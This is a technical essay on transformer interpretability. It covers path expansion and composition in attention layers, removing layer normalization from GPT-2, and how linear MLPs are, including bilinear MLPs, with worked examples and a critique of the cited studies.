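To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices of each pair and compared the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. For K-composition the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They subtracted the value that random matrices would give. The diagram they first published showed significant composition only between one previous-token head and the induction heads, and they concluded that the other heads amounted to a larger collection of skip-trigrams. But a bug in their matrix library had made the model look simpler than it was. The corrected diagram has more composition in it, and two of the induction heads turn out to rely also on a head that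 attends to the last several tokens.

Two heads can have a large product and still contribute little on real text, so the paper also measures each kind of term by its effect on the model's loss, the standard score for prediction errors. The researchers ran the model once to save its attention patterns, then ran it again with those patterns frozen. In this second run they saved each head's output but added nothing to the stream, so only the direct path reached the logits. In the next run they added the saved outputs to the stream, which added the single-head terms. The complete model also includes the virtual heads. The fall in loss at each stage is the joint contribution of all the terms added at that stage.

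In this model the 144 virtual heads together had a "pretty small marginal effect". The direct path and the 24 single-head terms accounted for most of the model's performance, and second-layer heads mattered more than first-layer heads. So one can drop 144 of the 169 terms with little loss of accuracy. Dropping them doesn't shorten the model's description, though, because every virtual head is a product of matrices that the single-head terms need anyway.

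The first layer also matters more than this measurement suggests. Because the researchers froze the attention patterns at their true values, the induction heads kept attending to the right places even in runs where the previous-token head's output never reached them. The test therefore measures only V-composition, not Q- or K-composition. Elhage and colleagues suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

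### Counting the paths

With attention frozen, a path can go through any one of the $H$ heads in a layer or skip the layer, so a model with $L$ layers has $(1+H)^L$ paths. Two layers of 12 heads give $13^2 = 169$ paths: 1 direct path, 24 single heads and 144 virtual heads. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its attention layers alone give $13^{12}$, or about $2.3\times10^{13}$ paths, nearly 190,000 for each of its 124 million parameters.

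If we also count each MLP as a node that a path can use or skip, each layer's MLP doubles the number of paths, which brings the total to about $9.5\times10^{16}$. But we can't compute the logits by adding up a separate term for each of these paths, because an MLP is nonlinear: its output for a sum of inputs is not the sum of its outputs for each input.

Most paths are long. In GPT-2 small's attention layers, only 9,649 paths use two heads or fewer, while 77 percent use eleven or twelve. The measurement on virtual heads in the two-layer model is therefore a poor guide to GPT-2 small, since no path in that model uses more than two heads.

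The number of terms in an attention score grows even faster. The score $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ contains the stream twice, once on the query side and once on the key side. In layer $l$, each copy is a sum over all paths through the $l-1$ earlier layers, so the score expands into $(1+H)^{2(l-1)}$ terms. For a second-layer head, there are 169 terms. One compares the two embeddings directly, 12 involve Q-composition alone, 12 involve K-composition alone, and 144 involve both. The matching term of an induction head is one of the 12 that involve K-composition alone.

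| | Two layers of 12 heads | GPT-2 small, attention layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 24 | 144 |
| Pairs of heads in different layers | 144 | 9,504 |
| Paths from tokens to logits | 169 | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| Terms in one last-layer attention score | 169 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |

### Why the model can run at all

A transformer can compute every score without listing its $10^{24}$ terms, which no computer could do. For example, computing $(1+2)(1+3)(1+4)$ as written takes three additions and two multiplications, while multiplying it out gives eight terms with the same total, 60. Similarly, each transformer layer reads one vector per position, regardless of how many paths contributed to it. GPT-2 small therefore evaluates 144 heads without forming the 23 trillion paths.

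Taylor makes the point more generally. Multiplying a network of tensors together gives the same answer in any order, but the amount of computation can differ greatly. In one of his examples, it grows exponentially with the number of tensors if the order is badly chosen, and only linearly if the order is good. The number of paths therefore limits what people can read without affecting what the model can compute.

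Interpretability researchers often avoid the problem by working with edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a graph whose nodes are usually heads and MLPs, with an edge between two nodes if the output of one can reach the input of the other through the residual stream. A circuit is a sparse subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges if we include the embedding and the output as nodes, or 32,491 if we also count each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Each of the $9.5\times10^{16}$ routes is a chain of these edges.

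In small models this gives a graph that a person can take in at once. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) treats each attention layer of a two-layer model as one node and gets 15 edges, including those for MLPs. It reports strong evidence that a sparse circuit governs each of the model's four algorithmic phases. However, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theorem showing that more than one circuit can reproduce the same behaviour. This isn't a problem for compression, which needs only one short description, but it means that finding a sparse circuit doesn't show that the rest of the network plays no part in the behaviour.

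### Do a few paths do most of the work?

Path expansion helps a reader only if a small number of terms accounts for most of the output. Researchers had this hope before they applied path expansion to transformers. In 2016 Andreas Veit and colleagues argued that residual networks, which also add each block's output to a running sum, behave like ensembles of relatively shallow networks. The gradient of such a network, which describes its response to very small changes, can be expanded exactly into exponentially many paths. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one bracket per block, each containing the sum of the identity and the block's derivative, so $L$ blocks give $2^L$ paths. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* that the output itself unrolls only into a sum whose number of terms grows linearly with depth, because the blocks are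 nonlinear.

Chen and colleagues try to extend the exponential expansion to the output. They replace each nonlinear block with a weighted average of truncated Taylor series around several points, one for each path that enters the block. This gives $2^L$ terms and a remainder. The remainder doesn't generally vanish, no matter how many orders of the series they keep, because a nonlinear block makes its inputs interact. For example, if a block squared its input, $(a+b)^2$ would contain $2ab$, which belongs to neither path alone.

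Even so, they report that in several GPT models the logits of their expansions had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the true logits, averaged over 100 sentences. I would discount this as evidence for short descriptions, because cosine similarity is a lenient test.

For two tokens, the logits (10, 9.9) and (9.9, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99995 but predict different tokens. The expansions in this comparison also don't isolate individual paths. Some have one term per block, and each term contains everything the earlier blocks computed.

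Individual paths did worse. Chen and colleagues followed the paths that run through a single first-layer head of OLMo-7B, an open language model, and found heads that seemed to specialize in LaTeX, in dates or in phrases such as "into account". When they removed four of these heads, the logits of the matching phrases fell by 0.0001 to 0.157. The paths suggest what a head does, but the heads account for very little of the prediction. Chen and colleagues think this is likely because other components do the same job and because the selected paths leave out the MLPs.

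Training may favour some paths over others. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues, 2024) derives how this happens in a simplified transformer. The model has no MLPs, every layer computes its attention from the raw input, and paths can't skip layers, so there are $H^L$ of them. If the network is very wide compared with the number of training examples, all paths count equally. With more examples, training gives more weight to the paths that suit the task and correlates the weights of different paths. In one synthetic task, the network had to tell from noisy data how often a hidden state switched, and the researchers could label one path as the good one and another as denoising.

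They also used the theory to shrink a trained network by removing its less relevant heads. This is compression in the strict sense, because the removed heads' weights no longer need to be stored. But removing a single head from GPT-2 small would eliminate one path in 13, or 1.8 trillion paths. Deleting weights can't remove just one long path, because all the paths through a head use the same matrices.

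The most direct evidence on individual paths comes from Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*. They obtain an exact sum over paths even for nonlinear networks by changing the input gradually from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real one. If $A^l_{i_l}$ is the activation of unit $i_l$ in layer $l$ and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, the contribution of a path is

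$$C_{i_0\dots i_L}=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L_{i_L}}{\partial A^{L-1}_{i_{L-1}}}\cdots\frac{\partial A^1_{i_1}}{\partial A^0_{i_0}}\,\frac{\partial A^0_{i_0}}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the two outputs, but they depend on the input and the baseline, so the list has to be recomputed for each new input.

A search algorithm finds the strongest paths without examining the rest. For each partial path, it computes an upper limit on the strength of any full path that starts that way, and it always extends the partial path with the highest limit. On a laptop, it searched a 12-layer MLP with about $10^{28}$ paths in time roughly proportional to the number of paths requested.

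Whether a few paths are enough depends on the network and on what the paths have to reproduce. In a model of a mouse's retina, the sum of 3 of 256 paths closely matched (correlation 0.95) one cell's receptive field at a peak of its firing. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues reconstructed one neuron's effect on the output using either paths or neurons, and the fraction of paths they needed was about 100 times smaller than the fraction of neurons. But that neuron has 64 times as many paths to the layer before the output (16,384) as there are neurons along them (256), so the number of paths needed was about the same as the number of neurons needed.

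### Dropping many small terms together

Terms that are negligible individually can have a large effect together. Suppose that each of the 23 trillion paths in GPT-2 small's attention layers added $10^{-13}$ to some token's logit. Together they would add 2.3, enough to multiply the token's odds against another token by ten. If their signs were random, the total would typically be only about $5\times10^{-7}$. Dropping every path below a certain size would remove the paths in both cases, even though only the first total is large enough to matter.

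Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, measures the difference with the ratio

$$R=\frac{\left(\sum_k t_k\right)^2}{\sum_k t_k^2},$$

where the $t_k$ are the contributions. The ratio is 0 if they cancel completely, about 1 on average if their signs are random, and $n$ if $n$ equal contributions all have the same sign.

Large terms can also cancel, which makes it risky to drop only some of them. Liu and colleagues studied a neuron in the digit classifier that was active on images of a 3 but barely changed the score for "3", because its strong positive and negative paths to that score almost cancelled. If the positive paths added 5.0 and the negative ones subtracted 4.9, dropping a tenth of the negative total would cause an error of 0.49, nearly five times the neuron's net effect.

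Which terms cancel depends on the output. Shu, an independent researcher, weakened the response of one group of 384 units in an image transformer by 10 percent. Changing the image's background then had a larger effect on one comparison between classes and a smaller effect on another. The shifts were tiny, under 0.0002 logits, but they went in opposite directions, so a list of dispensable units made for one output may be wrong for another. Shu also finds that grouping the units coarsely, for example by path type, makes cancellation harder to see.

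The two-layer measurement groups its terms this way, by the number of heads on the path. The 144 virtual heads may have had little joint effect because each was weak, or because strong ones cancelled each other out. If they cancelled out, a summary that kept only the strongest few could predict text worse than one that left out all 144.

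## GPT-2 with its layer normalization folded, frozen and removed

The path counts for GPT-2 small left out layer normalization, which the model applies 25 times at every position: before each of its 12 attention layers, before each of its 12 MLPs, and before the unembedding. If $x$ is the stream's vector at one position and has $d$ entries, the operation is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu\mathbf 1}{\sigma}+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_i x_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2}.$$

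Here $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ are learned vectors. Implementations also add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. Of the four steps, only the division by $\sigma$ complicates path expansion.

### What folds into the next matrix

Centring is linear, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. As a matrix it is $C = I-\frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^T$. The gain is a diagonal matrix and the bias is a constant. If the next layer multiplies its input by $W$ and adds $b$, then

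$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x)+b=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,W_{\mathrm{eff}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{eff}},\qquad W_{\mathrm{eff}}=W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C,\qquad b_{\mathrm{eff}}=b+W\beta .$$

This weight folding leaves every output unchanged but hardly shortens the model's description. Folding the 24 normalizations inside GPT-2 small's blocks removes 36,864 numbers, or 0.03 percent of the model. Folding the final normalization, which comes after the blocks, would lengthen the description, because GPT-2 uses a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Only the unembedding needs the gain, so folding it in would require a second copy of the matrix, with 38.6 million entries.

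*Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis in which the gains add nothing to what a model can compute if the model normalizes each layer's input as GPT-2 does. They help mainly by speeding up training, because they change how the matrices after them learn.

Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, points out that the two kinds of normalization are equivalent after folding. Centring everything the layers write to the stream keeps the stream's mean at zero, so its standard deviation equals its root mean square.

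### Why the division doesn't fold

The scale $\sigma$ depends on everything in the stream at that position. If one head writes (3, −3, 0, 0) to an otherwise empty four-dimensional stream, the mean is 0 and $\sigma$ is 2.12, so the head's nonzero entries are normalized to 1.41 and −1.41. If another head then adds (0, 0, 4, −4), which is orthogonal to the first vector, $\sigma$ rises to 3.54. The next layer now receives the first head's entries as 0.85 and −0.85, a 40 percent reduction, even though that head's output hasn't changed.

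In general, if the stream is a sum of path contributions $p_k$, then

$$\sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_k\sum_l\,(Cp_k)\cdot(Cp_l),$$

so every path changes the size of every other. For the attention paths of GPT-2 small, this double sum has about $5\times10^{26}$ terms at the final normalization. But all these interactions act through a single number per position, which multiplies the whole vector without changing its direction. Anyone who knows $\sigma$ can treat the rest of the operation as linear.

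### Freezing the scale on one input

The simplest remedy is to freeze every $\sigma$ at its value on one text, as one can do with attention patterns. A text of 1,024 tokens has only 25,600 of these scales, compared with about 76 million attention weights.

As with frozen attention, the result is exact for that run but can incorrectly predict the effect of removing a path. In the example, removing the first head's vector lowers the first entry from 0.85 to 0, just as it would with the scale frozen. But it also lowers $\sigma$ from 3.54 to 2.83, which raises the third entry from 1.13 to 1.41. With the scale frozen, the third entry would stay at 1.13.

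Direct logit attribution, a standard way to measure what a component adds to a prediction, uses this shortcut when it multiplies the component's output by the unembedding and divides by the recorded scale. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) checked the shortcut for every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 texts. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recomputed the normalization, and measured the change in the correct token's logit. The shortcut was off by 49 percent of the average size of the effect. That error is large, though some of it may be a shift shared by all the logits, which wouldn't affect the model's probabilities.

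### Replacing the scale with a constant

If $\sigma$ were nearly the same everywhere, one could remove normalization from the model by replacing $\sigma$ with its average and folding that constant into $W_{\mathrm{eff}}$ too. Heimersheim had reason to hope this would work, since $\sigma$ varies little from text to text except at the first position and at the markers that separate documents.

But when Heimersheim replaced all the scales at once in a model with its original weights, the loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, and further training didn't repair the model. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. GPT-2 small normally has a loss of about 3, and guessing evenly among all 50,257 tokens would give 10.8, so the damaged model did worse than chance by giving high probability to wrong tokens.

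The first position probably causes some of the damage. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium, the length of the stream vector at this position jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at one early layer, while the vectors at other positions stay much shorter. A constant that suits the other positions would leave this vector several times too large. This would affect many heads, because in 55 percent of them the first token receives at least 30 percent of the attention.

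### Training the model to do without it

Heimersheim therefore removed the normalizations one at a time while continuing to train GPT-2 small, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They trained on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's original training data. To remove each normalization, they fixed $\sigma$ at its current average, then trained the model for a few steps so it could recover before the next removal.

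They treated the normalization before an attention layer as two, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, because removing these separately made training more stable. In GPT-2 small they began at step 20 with the MLPs, from the first block to the last, and removed one every two steps. At step 44 they moved on to the queries and keys, and at step 68 to the values. The normalization before the unembedding went last, at step 104, and training continued to step 300. An additional penalty discouraged differences in $\sigma$ between positions:

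$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2\big],$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the average over ordinary positions and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. They measured it only at the final normalization, which every path has to pass through.

Extra training on OpenWebText improves GPT-2's score on that dataset, with or without normalization. A fair test therefore compares the model without normalization to a copy that kept it and was trained for the same number of steps.

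| GPT-2 model | Parameters | Tokens used for removal | Loss with normalization | Loss without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 157 million | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 355 million | 259 million | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 774 million | 310 million | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 1.5 billion | 413 million | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.025 in loss means the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) falls by 2.5 percent. For GPT-2 small it falls by 6.5 percent, which isn't trivial. Heimersheim roughly estimates that a 0.05 difference in loss separates a model of 117 million parameters from one of 93 million trained with the same amount of compute. Training longer didn't close the gap, so normalization seems to provide a small benefit that the models can't fully replace.

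Removing layer normalization from GPT-2 XL took only 2.6 times as much text as removing it from GPT-2 small, although XL has about 12 times as many parameters. Baroni and colleagues infer that removal should be feasible in still larger models. But the trend rests on four hand-tuned schedules, and the two largest models took a lot of expensive tuning. An early version of the method, without the penalty, worked on GPT-2 small but failed on the larger models.

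### A few texts where it goes badly wrong

On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the version of GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130, but its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Three of the 10,000 texts caused the high average. They contain characters, such as tabs, that never occurred in the OpenWebText data, and the model's loss on some of the tokens after those characters was more than a million. When Baroni and colleagues filtered out such texts, the loss was only 0.025 above the original's.

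Normalization makes a failure of this size impossible. Before the gain is applied, a normalized vector always has length $\sqrt d$, which is 40 for GPT-2 XL, so no logit can exceed a limit set by the weights, whatever the text. The model without normalization has no such limit. It is a close substitute for GPT-2 XL by average loss on ordinary text, but not if the stated error has to hold for every possible input.

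Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, avoided the blow-up. They fade all the normalizations out together, using a mixture

$$g\,\mathrm{LN}(x)+(1-g)\,\big(c\,\tilde\gamma\odot(x-\mu\mathbf 1)+\beta\big),$$

in which $g$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0, $c$ is a constant and $\tilde\gamma$ is a learned gain. Their version of GPT-2 XL with no normalization scored 2.65 on The Pile. On OpenWebText it did slightly worse than the one by Baroni and colleagues, 2.531 against 2.505.

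They also explain why the last normalization is the hardest to remove. With it in place, lengthening the final stream vector has no effect on the logits. Without it, once the correct token has the highest logit, a longer vector makes the model more certain and lowers the loss, so training keeps lengthening the vector. Kanavalau and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that ties the vector's scale to a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues use a penalty that only keeps the scale similar across positions, so the vectors can all grow together.

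### What becomes easier to analyse

Removing normalization reduces the error of direct logit attribution from 49 percent to zero, because it makes the step from the final residual stream to the logits linear.

Removing layer normalization doesn't make attribution patching more accurate. Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching, in which a researcher copies an internal vector from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from the gradient, without a separate run for each vector. Researchers had blamed normalization for its errors. Baroni and colleagues compared the two methods on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name, and the errors were about the same with and without normalization. They conclude that the errors probably come from the other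 nonlinearities, which are the softmax and the MLPs' activation function.

Removing layer normalization doesn't shorten the model's description either. The model computes its normalization scales from each input rather than storing them, and the constants that replace them are absorbed into weight matrices whose size doesn't change. Removal does allow an exact decomposition, because the attention paths no longer rescale one another when attention patterns are frozen.

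### The neurons that relied on the division

The original GPT-2 does use normalization for at least one purpose. In 2024 Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues described "confidence neurons" in the last MLP, which have large output weights but write mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. These neurons barely change which token has the highest logit, but they increase $\sigma$, so the final normalization shrinks all the logits together.

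The four-dimensional example works the same way if the unembedding ignores the last two coordinates and uses the first two normalized entries as the logits of two tokens. Without the second vector, the logits are 1.41 and −1.41, which gives the first token a probability of 94 percent. Adding the second vector makes the model less certain without favouring either token: the logits shrink to 0.85 and −0.85, and the first token's probability drops to 85 percent.

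Baroni and colleagues held the three strongest confidence neurons of GPT-2 Medium at their average activations. In the original model, this reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely they are spread, by more than 3 percent, while the loss changed by 0.1 percent. Neither changed in the model without normalization, where the same neurons still had large weights but no longer had a way to affect the output.

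The models without normalization were also overconfident. The average gap between GPT-2 Medium's confidence and its accuracy rose to 0.034, from about 0.019 in the original. (The paper prints 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Extra training may be responsible for some of this, since it weakened the confidence neurons even in the copy that kept its normalization. For GPT-2 XL the gap was 0.025 without normalization and 0.022 with it. The confidence neurons don't explain all of the increase in loss from removing normalization. Disabling them in the normalized copy of GPT-2 small made its entropy match that of the version without normalization, but the two still differed in loss by about 0.06.

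### How much the result settles

Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". That seems right for these models at inference, if it means that a network of the same size can predict text almost as well with fixed scales. It is less clear that a description of the original GPT-2 can leave normalization out. The original stops working when constants replace its scales, and the retrained network has different weights, treats the first token differently and has inactive confidence neurons. Two models can also have the same average loss but disagree about many individual tokens. Heimersheim leaves open whether findings about the retrained network would carry over to the original, but thinks that understanding any capable language model would be worthwhile.

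Normalization can perform a computation that some tasks need. The power method finds a matrix's dominant direction by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling the result to a fixed length. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer layer without normalization can't learn to do this step exactly, even when the training data include the correct result of every step. The layer's output is a polynomial in its input, and dividing by a vector's length is not a polynomial operation. GPT-2 evidently has little need for such divisions when it predicts ordinary text.

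### Newer and larger models

The largest model in these experiments, GPT-2 XL, dates from 2019. Later models' switch to RMSNorm shouldn't be a barrier in itself, because RMSNorm and layer normalization are equivalent after folding. Kanavalau and colleagues gradually removed RMSNorm while training models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. The final loss rose by 0.8 to 1.8 percent when they removed every normalization layer, and by slightly less when they kept the final one. They warn that this doesn't show that the method works for models with billions of parameters, which can contain extreme activations that the small ones don't.

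Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 normalizations from a model of GPT-2 small's size in which he had also replaced the softmax and the activation function with piecewise-linear functions. The loss rose by only 0.0087, although the model had 5,000 more training steps than the version he compared it with, so the true cost may be higher. A linear last step allowed him to state an exact guarantee. If token $y$ leads token $t$ by a margin $m$, and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are their rows of the unembedding, then $y$ keeps its lead under every change of at most $\epsilon$ in each entry of the final stream vector exactly when

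$$m>\epsilon\,\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1 ,$$

where the right-hand side adds up the absolute differences between the two rows. He used this condition to verify a circuit of three edges that chooses the right closing quotation mark on 1,280 prompts. To get there he had to replace attention heads with short programs and retrain parts of them, so the guarantee covers the model he built and not the one he started from.

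Some researchers train without normalization from the start. In 2025 Jiachen Zhu and colleagues replaced each normalization with $\tanh(\alpha x)$, applied to each entry separately, and got competitive results. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) presents a search for better functions of the same kind. *MXNorm* (2026), which tries to reduce the computation normalization needs, describes such functions as slow to compute. The functions also don't help path expansion, because a frozen $\tanh$ needs a separate multiplier for each entry of the vector (768 at GPT-2 small's width), while a frozen normalization needs only one scale per position.

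Peri-LN, a 2025 design, complicates the algebra further by normalizing each layer's output as well as its input. If a model normalizes the sum of a layer's heads before adding it to the stream, a large output from one head shrinks the contributions of the layer's other heads. The gain of this normalization also can't fold into a following matrix, because the model next adds the result to the stream.

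## Feed-forward layers: ReLU, GELU and the bilinear replacement

If we froze GPT-2's attention patterns and removed its layer normalization, its attention layers would split exactly into paths. But half of its layers are MLPs, and in GPT-2 small these hold 57 million of the 124 million parameters. Path expansion works for an MLP's two matrices but not for the activation function between them, which acts separately on each of 3,072 numbers.

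### Why the paths stop

The simplest activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose that a unit has a bias of −3 and that two paths each add 2 to its input. With only one path present, the unit computes ReLU(2 − 3) = 0. With both, it computes ReLU(2 + 2 − 3) = 1, so the output is not the sum of what each path produces alone. If we split the output equally between the paths, each path's share depends on which others are present. Each share is 0.5 with two paths, but if a third path also added 2, the output would be 3 and each share would rise to 1.

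GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that has the same problem. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$.

In *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022), Mickus, Paperno and Constant rewrote the output vectors of BERT, an early Google language model, as a sum of four terms: the embedding, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the biases. They called the MLP term the "single bottleneck" that prevents a fully linear decomposition. Attention and normalization are nonlinear only through scalars that multiply whole vectors, and one can freeze those scalars. One can also freeze an MLP, but that requires fixing many more numbers.

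### One linear map for each on/off pattern

On a given input, every ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off. If $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a one for each unit that is on and a zero for each that is off, then

$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)=W_2\,D(x)\,(W_1x+b_1).$$

While the pattern $D$ stays the same, the layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, so the contributions from different paths sum. In the example, the unit is on when both paths are present, and its output is made up of 2 from each path and −3 from the constant. If we remove one path but keep the pattern frozen, we predict an output of −1, whereas the unit would switch off and output 0.

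A description that covers every input would need one matrix for each pattern. With 3,072 units there are $2^{3072}$ combinations, or about $10^{925}$. Not all of them can occur, because each unit switches along a flat boundary in a space of 768 dimensions, and 3,072 such boundaries divide the space into at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{768}\binom{3072}{k}$$

regions. That is still more than $10^{748}$. The layer's 4.7 million weights generate every matrix on this list, so they are a far shorter description than the list itself.

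A GELU unit multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$ instead of switching cleanly on or off, so freezing it means storing that multiplier. GPT-2 small needs 36,864 multipliers per position, compared with 25 normalization scales. A text of 1,024 tokens needs about 38 million multipliers, half the number of its attention weights.

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) combines all of this into a single linear operator for the whole transformer, with an entry for every pair of input and output coordinates at every pair of positions. For GPT-2 small and a text of 1,024 tokens, that would be about 620 billion entries, 5,000 times the number of parameters, and each new text would need its own operator. The paper uses it as a richer alternative to maps of attention weights, which is reasonable, but the operator makes the description much longer.

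### How close trained MLPs are to linear

The activation function in a trained MLP might have so little effect that a single matrix could replace the whole MLP. In GPT-2 small, this would cut each MLP from 4.7 million parameters to 0.6 million. Mickus and colleagues tested this on BERT by fitting the best linear map to each MLP on almost 900,000 tokens from European Parliament debates. The maps left 30 to 60 percent of the variance in the outputs unexplained.

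Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, found a much wider range in three small models. Linear maps explained 99.6 percent of the variance in GPT-2's third MLP but only 22 percent in its ninth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function as GPT-2, but its second MLP was 45 percent linear, compared with 95 percent for GPT-2's. How linear a layer is therefore depends on what it learned as well as on its design. Each model's layer-by-layer profile stayed much the same on encyclopedia articles, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, but the exact figures vary with the data sampled. For GPT-2's eleventh MLP, Whipp reports 43, 67 and 74 percent from different samples and splits of the same corpus.

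Explained variance can also be a poor measure of error. A linear map explains 99.6 percent of the variance in the output of GPT-2's third MLP, but only because one direction carries nearly all of that variance. For the median output coordinate, the map explains only 16 percent. In llama-160m, a linear map explains 96 percent of the first MLP's variance, yet replacing the MLP with that map raises the model's perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss, so lower is better) by 76 from a base of about 41. The same kind of substitution in GPT-2's second MLP raises perplexity by only 0.77 from a base of 64.

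Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured perplexity directly, replacing one MLP at a time in six models.

| Model | MLPs tested | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | all but the first | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | all 36 | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% | 118% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% | 31.7% |
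| Pythia-2.8B | all 32 | 1.9% | 513% |

These results are encouraging for GPT-2, but perplexity rises more when several layers are replaced together. Replacing 12 MLPs in GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 246 percent, and further training of the rest of the model only reduced that increase to 72 percent.

Replacing four of GPT-2 Medium's MLPs with linear maps and training the model further on Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity by 13.5 percent. Balogh concludes that the MLPs in those layers had been "actively harmful". The control experiment doesn't support this, because a copy that kept all its MLPs improved by 14.8 percent with the same amount of training compute. A third version improved by 17.3 percent, but it mixed each linear map with the original MLP and so needed both. The four linear maps do compress the model, but modestly, making it about 8 percent smaller with a perplexity about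 1.5 percent higher than the control's.

A token's identity is a poor guide to whether an MLP needs its nonlinearity. Balogh first thought the need depended on whether the token was a function word such as "the" or "of", but a list of 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinearity in one set of Wikipedia articles had almost no predictive value on others, with a correlation of 0.04. In GPT-2, a simple classifier that takes the stream's vector as input could send 25 to 56 percent of positions to the linear map while degrading performance by under one percent per layer. This works mainly because most positions barely need the nonlinearity, and the classifier predicts individual cases only slightly better than chance.

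It is unclear whether larger models are more linear. In the Pythia family, the median performance loss from replacing an MLP fell with model size. But Whipp found that linear maps explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variance in two MLPs of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and a newer MLP design.

### Replacing the activation function with a product

If trained MLPs can't do without nonlinearity, one can give them a kind that algebra handles better. Many newer models already use gated MLPs, which multiply two linear maps of the input entry by entry after passing one of them through an activation function. A bilinear MLP leaves the activation function out:

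$$y=P\big[(Wx)\odot(Vx)\big].$$

If two paths $p$ and $q$ enter the layer, the product multiplies out exactly:

$$W(p+q)\odot V(p+q)=Wp\odot Vp+Wp\odot Vq+Wq\odot Vp+Wq\odot Vq .$$

So path expansion can continue through the layer, but with a term for every pair of incoming paths. The two middle terms serve the same function as the ReLU unit in the first example, because they are zero unless both paths are present.

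Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, collect all these interactions in a third-order tensor, an array of numbers with three indices instead of a matrix's two:

$$y_a=\sum_{i,j}b_{aij}\,x_i x_j,\qquad b_{aij}=\sum_k P_{ak}W_{ki}V_{kj}.$$

The tensor reproduces the layer exactly for every input, without holding any part of the computation fixed. But a layer with 768 inputs, 768 outputs and 3,072 internal units has 7.1 million weights, while its tensor has 227 million distinct entries, even counting $b_{aij}$ and $b_{aji}$ as one.

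To shorten it, Pearce and colleagues pick one output direction at a time. The tensor then reduces to a symmetric matrix $Q$, and the output in that direction is $x^TQx$. If $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of $Q$ and $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues,

$$x^TQx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i^Tx)^2 .$$

Each eigenvector contributes separately, and dropping those with small eigenvalues gives the best approximation to $Q$ of a given rank. For example, the product of two inputs has one positive and one negative eigenvalue:

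$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

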